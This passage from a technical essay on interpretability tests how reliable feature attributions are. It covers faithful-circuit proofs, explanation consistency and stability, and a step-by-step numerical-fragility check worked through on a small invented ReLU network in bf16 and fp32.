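| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 19.2 | 100% | 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 15.8 | 100% | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 29.6 | 100% | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 3 min |

The 100% is guaranteed because the search never accepts a circuit that fails. It is more informative that most of the ordinary circuits failed and that fixing them took only one to three extra components on average. A second kind of proof covers replacing the removed components with any values the full model could produce for inputs in the region. Circuits found by setting removed components to zero or to their average met this standard in 33 to 63% of cases.

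Both kinds of proof are slow to compute, taking between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit on average even on these small image classifiers. Current verifiers are of limited use for state-of-the-art models.

A circuit proved to be faithful may not be the only one. Hadad and colleagues give a toy model with six components that combines their outputs by XOR, which is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The model outputs x₂. The first component computes x₂, so it is a faithful circuit by itself. The second computes x₁ and the fourth computes x₁ XOR x₂, so together they also give x₂. These two circuits share no components, both match the model on every input, and neither contains an unnecessary component. An explanation can therefore be provably stable and accurate about the output, and still be one of several that identify entirely different components.

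### Measuring whether the explanation changes with the model

If an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does, one can test for that directly. Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, proposes such a test:

1. Divide an image into 15 to 20 patches and blank out random combinations of them, 5,000 times.
2. For each patch, work out how well the prediction holds up when the patch stays visible.
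3. Do the same for the explanation, using the rank correlation between the old and new scores.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two resulting lists of patches. It is 1 if the prediction and the explanation depend on the patches in the same order, and about 0 for random explanations.

On handwritten digits, nearly every method averaged above 0.6. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, LRP fell from 0.609 to −0.012 and GradCAM scored only 0.052, while DeepLIFT did best at 0.351. Tan attributes the drop to more complex data and models, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the model, because each dataset had its own network. A similar test blanked out groups of weights instead of patches, and the averages were much lower, between 0.14 and 0.32 even on the digits.

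Tan also asked 21 people to rate explanations of a larger model's predictions on ImageNet photographs. Integrated gradients and GradCAM got relatively high ratings and high consistency, while plain gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT did worse on both. But people can't see what a model computes, so their ratings measure whether an explanation looks convincing. The ranking was also very different on CIFAR-10, where DeepLIFT was best and GradCAM was near the bottom. Tan acknowledges that blanked-out images are unlike the models' training data, which may distort the results.

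A more basic problem is that the test uses only the correlation between a method's old and new scores, so it can't detect scores assigned to the wrong features. If a faulty program reversed the sign of every score, or moved each pixel's score to another pixel in a fixed pattern, the correlations and the test result would stay the same. A highly consistent explanation changes when the prediction changes, but it could still highlight the wrong features.

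### Is stability a requirement?

Researchers disagree about whether an unstable explanation is a bad one. Xue and colleagues consider stability a key property of a reliable attribution, but add that it makes sense only for a model and an explanation method considered together. Chen and colleagues go further, with an example in which an attack on a picture of a ship shifts part of the explanation from the hull to the wheelhouse. They grant that the wheelhouse may be one of the model's real reasons, but object that such inconsistency "raises confusion and mistrust".

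The case for this view is that users tend to assume an explanation also applies to similar inputs, as Subhash and colleagues note. Suppose the lender tells the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.49 that savings secured the loan. The applicant gives up the salaried job, the debt ratio rises to 0.51, and the next application fails. The explanation was correct but still led to a bad decision. With the smoothed scores of 0.54 and 0.46, the applicant would have had a hint that the salary mattered too.

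On the other view, an explanation should be as sensitive as the model, and instability that comes from the model is a finding to report. A developer looking for faults would want to know that the lender's model switches abruptly from savings to salary, and smoothing would hide this. Subhash and colleagues take a middle position, that explanations should be as stable as they can be while remaining faithful. This seems right for methods such as SmoothGrad, where the user can choose how much to smooth. It doesn't help the applicant near the threshold, who would be better served by a faithful explanation that also mentions the threshold.

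To judge stability against the model, we also have to decide what counts as a change in the model. If we compare explanations with outputs, we would wrongly reject the correct explanation for the applicant with both savings and a salary, because the output is the same on both sides of the threshold. The versions of relative stability that Agarwal and colleagues base on hidden layers could avoid this mistake if the switch shows up in the layer they measure.

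## How would one test a single attribution for numerical fragility?

An analyst who has one attribution and doubts its numbers can test it in six steps:

1. Repeat the identical run.
2. Check that the scores add up to a known total, if the method has one.
3. Compute the cancellation factor of each score.
4. Recompute the scores in higher precision.
5. Add random noise the size of a rounding error, then larger noise.
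6. Intervene directly on a few features or components and compare the results with their scores.

The steps are ordered roughly from least to most computation. The order also matters for interpretation, because a change in step 4 or 5 is meaningful only if it is larger than the variation in step 1.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network is an invented illustration:

h₁ = ReLU(21x₁)
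h₂ = ReLU(19x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(8x₂ − 5x₃)
y = 39h₁ − 43h₂ + 2h₃

All three inputs are 1. In exact arithmetic the output is 819 − 817 + 6 = 8.

Suppose the analyst scores the inputs by gradient times input in bf16, rounding after every multiplication and addition. Between 512 and 1,024, bf16 numbers are 4 apart, so 819 becomes 820 and 817 becomes 816. The scores are then 4 for x₁, 16 for x₂ and −10 for x₃, and the output is 10. (Hardware that multiplies in bf16 but adds in fp32 would correctly give x₁ a score of 2, because it wouldn't round the two products before subtracting them.)

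### Repeat the run, then add up the scores

Two runs of the same program can differ because the software adds terms in a different order. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives examples in both fp32 and bf16. PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2026) warns that mathematically identical calculations can give bitwise different results on another device, in another release, or when a program processes inputs in a batch instead of one by one. It is therefore worth repeating the run once unchanged and once with a different batch size.

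Lee repeated the gradient computation on Gemma-4-12B as a control. The fp32 gradients were identical across runs, and the bf16 gradients had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9989 between runs. Variation between runs therefore couldn't explain why the bf16 and fp32 gradients were almost unrelated in the lower layers.

If the method uses random draws, as sampled Shapley values do, the analyst should first hold the draws fixed and then change them. The additional variation from changing the draws is sampling error.

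In the illustration, repeating the run exactly gives identical scores, which shows only that the same rounding errors recur. Changing the order of the additions reveals more. Adding the 6 before subtracting gives 820 + 6 = 826, which rounds to 824, and 824 − 816 = 8. The output changes from 10 to 8, while the scores stay the same.

Adding up the scores takes almost no compute, but it requires a known total to compare against, which patching scores lack. Gradient times input has one here because this ReLU network has no biases. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a library for explaining reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library's tests check that all the components' contributions plus the bias equal the model's reward. This holds only if the contributions include the scale factor of the final normalisation, which Nadaf's formula leaves out.

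Failing this check is good evidence of a bug or an approximation error, but passing it is only weak evidence that the scores are accurate. In the illustration, the bf16 scores sum to 4 + 16 − 10 = 10, which matches the bf16 output because the same two rounding errors affect both. Comparing the sum with the true output of 8 would have revealed the error, so the output used in the check should come from a higher-precision run if possible.

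### Measure the cancellation and add digits

The score of x₁ is the sum of two path products, 819 and −817, so its cancellation factor is (819 + 817)/2 = 818. Multiplying this factor by the unit roundoff gives a rough worst-case relative error for x₁ of 320% in bf16 and 0.005% in fp32. The other two inputs have one path each and a factor of 1. The factor can therefore be used to decide which scores need recomputing and whether fp32 will be enough.

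An analyst who has only the bf16 numbers would get (820 + 816)/4 = 409, which is half the true factor but still large enough to flag the attribution as fragile. Computing the numerator takes one extra backward pass with absolute values.

The recomputation should change only the arithmetic. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) computes its reference in 64-bit arithmetic from the exact numbers stored in bf16. Loading a more precise copy of the weights would also change the model, so the comparison would mix the effect of rounding with the effect of different weights.

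Some default software settings can spoil the comparison. According to PyTorch, convolutions on recent Nvidia hardware use the TF32 format unless an analyst switches it off. TF32 uses only the first 10 bits of each number's fraction, even if the program stores the number in fp32. A similar default lets some hardware round partial sums to bf16 during bf16 matrix multiplication, so two "bf16" runs may also use different arithmetic.

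Moving from bf16 to fp32 roughly doubles memory use. Lee needed about 49 GB instead of 25 GB for a training run. To check whether fp32 is accurate enough to serve as the reference, one can repeat a small case in 64-bit arithmetic.

In fp32 the illustration's scores are 2, 16 and −10, and the output is 8. So x₁'s bf16 score was twice what it should have been.

### Add noise of the right size

Higher precision reveals an error but doesn't show whether an unstable algorithm or an ill-conditioned problem caused it. To find out, the analyst adds noise as large as bf16's rounding errors to the data in the high-precision run and recomputes the score. If the score barely changes, the algorithm caused the error. If the score changes by about as much as the original error, the problem is ill-conditioned.

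The test should add noise to the data of the problem, meaning the weights, the inputs or the stored activations. Adding noise at every step of the calculation wouldn't distinguish an ill-conditioned problem from an unstable algorithm, because both would magnify it.

Rounding changes each number in proportion to its own size, so the test noise should too, as it does when Lee's test multiplies each number by 1 + σε. Noise scaled to a vector's average size can be too large for its small entries. For example, a vector with one entry of 1,000 and 999 entries of 1 has a root-mean-square size of 31.6, so noise at σ = 0.001 of that size moves every entry by about 0.03. That is 3% of each small entry, about 30 times the intended 0.1%. Lee suspects that a few very large entries explain why noise of this kind broke a Gemma-4 gradient that properly scaled noise left intact, but didn't test this.

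A sensible starting level is σ = 10⁻⁷, about the size of fp32's rounding errors. If that already changes the score, fp32 isn't a valid reference. The analyst can then raise σ tenfold at a time until it reaches the size of the errors that occur in bf16. These can exceed the rounding error of a single operation because errors accumulate from layer to layer.

One draw per level isn't enough. On one of Lee's prompts, two draws at σ = 10⁻⁴ gave cosines of 0.70 and −0.38 with the original gradient. On another, two draws at 10⁻⁵ gave 1.00 and 0.23. Ten draws at each of five levels take 50 runs, which is practical for one explanation but not for thousands.

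A noise test can also miss fragility if the noise goes in the wrong place. In the illustration, small noise on h₁, h₂ and h₃ would change no gradient, because a ReLU network's gradient depends only on the weights and on which neurons are active, so the noise has to go on the weights. Raising the weight of 21 by 0.1%, to 21.021, lifts the first product to 819.819 and the score of x₁ from 2 to 2.819. Noise of σ = 0.001 on all the weights typically moves that score by 1.6. Relative noise can't change a zero, so if a subtraction has already returned 0, the noise has to go on the numbers that went into it.

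An analyst can also measure the slope directly by moving an input slightly, but the step must be large enough to change the output by more than the rounding error. In the illustration, raising x₁ by 0.00001 should raise the output by 0.00002. But fp32 numbers near 819 are 0.000061 apart, so the measured slope can't come out as 2. A step of 0.01 gives the right slope to within 1%. Lee found the same limit in Gemma-4, where moving the weights by a total distance of 10⁻⁶ changed the loss too little to measure in fp32.

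### Intervene on a few components

To detect a bad approximation, the analyst has to change something in the model and measure the effect. In the illustration, this means setting one input to 0 and running the network again. The steps so far can't detect a bad approximation because they all recompute the same approximate quantity.

| Invented illustration | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in bf16 | 4 | 16 | −10 |
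| Cancellation factor | 818 | 1 | 1 |
| Score in fp32 | 2 | 16 | −10 |
| Typical change, weight noise of 10⁻⁷ | 0.0002 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Typical change, weight noise of 10⁻³ | 1.6 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Output after setting the input to 0 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| Fall in output | 2 | 6 | −10 |
| Reading | Ill-conditioned | Poor linear approximation | No fault found |

The score of x₂ passed every earlier step, yet removing x₂ lowers the output by 6 instead of 16, because neuron h₃ switches off once x₂ falls below 0.625 and lowering x₂ further has no effect. A reliability score based on curvature would be 0 here, since a ReLU network's Hessian is zero away from its kinks. The score of x₁ failed several steps in bf16, but it matches the intervention's effect exactly when computed in fp32, which removes the rounding error.

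Each direct measurement takes one run. For a reward model with 8 billion parameters, Nadaf reports that computing every component's direct contribution takes about 10 seconds, while patching all 64 attention and MLP layers takes about 30 minutes, or 28 seconds per layer. Patching ten layers would take under five minutes.

The intervention also has to measure the quantity that the score estimates. Nadaf compared direct contributions with patching effects for six combinations of model and preference example, and the rank correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.13. In one case the last layer's MLP had the largest direct contribution, 5.60, while the first layer's MLP had the largest patching effect, 30.31. Patching includes indirect effects that direct contributions leave out, so the two can differ even when both are accurate, and their disagreement isn't evidence of numerical fragility.

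Checking only the highest-scoring components would miss any whose scores are low because of cancellation. To get a representative sample, Zhang and colleagues measure equal numbers of components from every level of estimated effect. Even if ten randomly chosen estimates all turn out to be good, up to 26% of the rest could still be bad, at 95% confidence.

### What each pattern means

| Higher precision | bf16-sized noise in the data | Direct intervention | Reading | Remedy |
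|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score changes | High-precision score barely moves | Agrees with the high-precision score | Unstable algorithm | Rewrite the calculation |
| Score changes | High-precision score moves about as much | Agrees with the high-precision score | Ill-conditioned problem | Use more accurate data, or report a range |
| Score stays the same | Score barely moves | Disagrees with the score | Poor linear approximation | Measure the effect directly, or recompute the gradient at several points |
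| Scores differ between two models or inputs, and each stays the same | Each score barely moves | Measured effects differ in the same way as the scores | Real change in the model's computation | Report both scores |

If the score changes only when the random draws change, the cause is sampling, and more draws will help.

Faults can also occur together, as ill-conditioning and a poor linear approximation did in Lee's lower-layer gradients. An ill-conditioned score can also change because the model itself has changed. Suppose a developer stores the illustration's weights in an 8-bit format with four significant bits. The weights 21 and 19 both become 20, 39 becomes 40 and 43 becomes 44. The score of x₁ is now 800 − 880 = −80, and the output is −74. Recomputing the score in higher precision gives the same result, and removing x₁ raises the output to 6, as a score of −80 predicts. The new score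 is therefore correct for the new model. It changed so much because the old score was a small difference between two large products.

This is also why fp32 doesn't make x₁'s score of 2 robust. The score is exactly right for these weights, but further training that changed them by 0.1% could easily double it or bring it close to zero.

### Compensated sums, random rounding and intervals

Numerical analysts have tools that could replace or extend some of these steps.

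Compensated summation reduces the error of a long sum by using a second number to store what rounding discards. For example, when 1 is added to 256 twice in bf16, ordinary addition gives 256 both times because 257 rounds down to 256. Compensated summation also gives 256 after the first addition, but it stores the missing 1. It then adds 2 instead of 1 and gets 258.

With compensated summation, the worst-case error hardly depends on the number of terms. It is about twice the unit roundoff times the cancellation factor, so for 1,000 terms and a factor of 4,000, the fp32 bound falls from 24% to 0.05%. But the method can't correct errors already in the terms, so with 820 and 816 it would still give x₁ a score of 4. Adding in 64-bit arithmetic helps about as much and takes less effort, so compensated summation is mainly useful where no wider format is available.

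Monte Carlo arithmetic rounds each result up or down at random and repeats the whole calculation several times. Digits that agree across runs are probably reliable. In the illustration, 819 and 817 can each round to 816 or 820, so x₁'s score comes out as 4, 0 or −4. If up and down are equally likely, the average is 0. If each number is proportionally more likely to round to the nearer value, the three outcomes have probabilities of 9/16, 6/16 and 1/16, and the average is the true score of 2. In both cases the sign can change between runs, so bf16 can't determine even the sign of the score.

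Chen (2026), in *Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators*, turns the spread into a number of reliable digits:

digits = log₁₀(√s · |mean| / (τ · standard deviation))

Here s is the number of runs, and τ comes from Student's t distribution (4.30 for three runs at 95% confidence). Three runs that gave 4, 0 and 4 would have a mean of 2.67 and a standard deviation of 2.31. The formula gives −0.3, so no digit is reliable.

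Several groups have applied random rounding to neural networks. *Numerical Stability of DeepGOPlus Inference* (2022) used ten runs to test a network that predicts protein function. Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Fuzzy PyTorch*, built a version of PyTorch with random rounding and ran models of up to 341 million parameters. They report that earlier tools slowed networks down by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and that theirs was 5 to 60 times faster than a leading earlier tool.

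One result suggests measuring the variation in an explanation's scores, not just in its top feature. In a model that detects Parkinson's disease from speech, accuracy kept about 6 digits under random rounding, as many as in ordinary runs, but the class probabilities kept only about 4. Choosing the most probable class hid this variation, and reporting only an explanation's top feature could do the same.

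They also found that max-pooling, which passes on the largest value in each patch of an image, picked different positions from run to run in the background of brain scans. This didn't affect the final output because later processing removed the background. But gradients flow back only through the positions that max-pooling picked, so I expect gradient maps to vary there from run to run.

No published study seems to have applied random rounding to attribution scores themselves, and current tools don't yet suit all of them. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues' software runs only on CPUs and leaves exponentials and logarithms unperturbed. Chen's software also runs on GPUs, but it was 128 and 1,124 times slower than normal in two small examples. Its backward pass treats rounding as if it changed nothing, and Chen warns that this does not certify the gradient. For now, random rounding suits attributions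 that need only forward passes, such as patching and Shapley values.

Interval arithmetic gives a guarantee instead of an estimate. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and widens the bounds whenever it rounds. In the illustration, both products lie in [816, 820], so the score of x₁ lies in [−4, 4]. These bounds are correct but not very helpful. Interval arithmetic often makes bounds far too wide because it doesn't track how quantities depend on each other. For example, if x lies in [0.9, 1.1], it computes x − x as [−0.2, 0.2] instead of 0. In a deep network, this excess width can grow at every layer. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues chose random rounding because interval arithmetic and similar exact methods often need extensive code changes and don't scale well to complex networks.

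### Where to set the threshold

No universal threshold exists for the cancellation factor, for the change under noise or for any other number in this procedure. Zhang and Wang's threshold flagged very different shares of components even in two analyses of one model. A threshold has to come from the model, task and attribution method at hand:

1. Decide how large an error would change the conclusion, such as 50% of a score or a change of sign.
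2. Choose components at random, including low-scoring ones, and find their correct scores by patching or in higher precision.
3. Compute the fragility measure for each, and pick the threshold that catches an acceptable share of the bad scores.
4. Test that threshold on new prompts, and repeat the calibration if the model, the precision or the typical prompt length changes.

The number of bad scores in the sample limits how precisely one can estimate the share that a threshold catches. With 50 bad scores, an estimate of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If 16% of scores are bad, as in Zhang and Wang's test of 3,600 estimates, finding 50 takes about 310 measurements. At Nadaf's 28 seconds per measurement, that is about two and a half hours.

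When no correct score is available, one can compare a score with the ordinary variation between runs. *A numerical variability approach to results stability tests* (2023) does this for software that processes brain scans. The test runs a trusted version many times with random rounding or different random seeds, then checks whether the result from another version falls outside the usual spread. If a feature's attribution score averaged 2.0 across such runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, a score of 2.15 would not be a concern, but 2.5 would need explaining.

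*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan and Ji, 2022) offers a similar test for noise in the input. The test gives a confidence interval for each feature's score and marks the features that are significantly important or unimportant. Both tests can show that a difference is larger than chance would explain, but a score with a consistent error would pass them.
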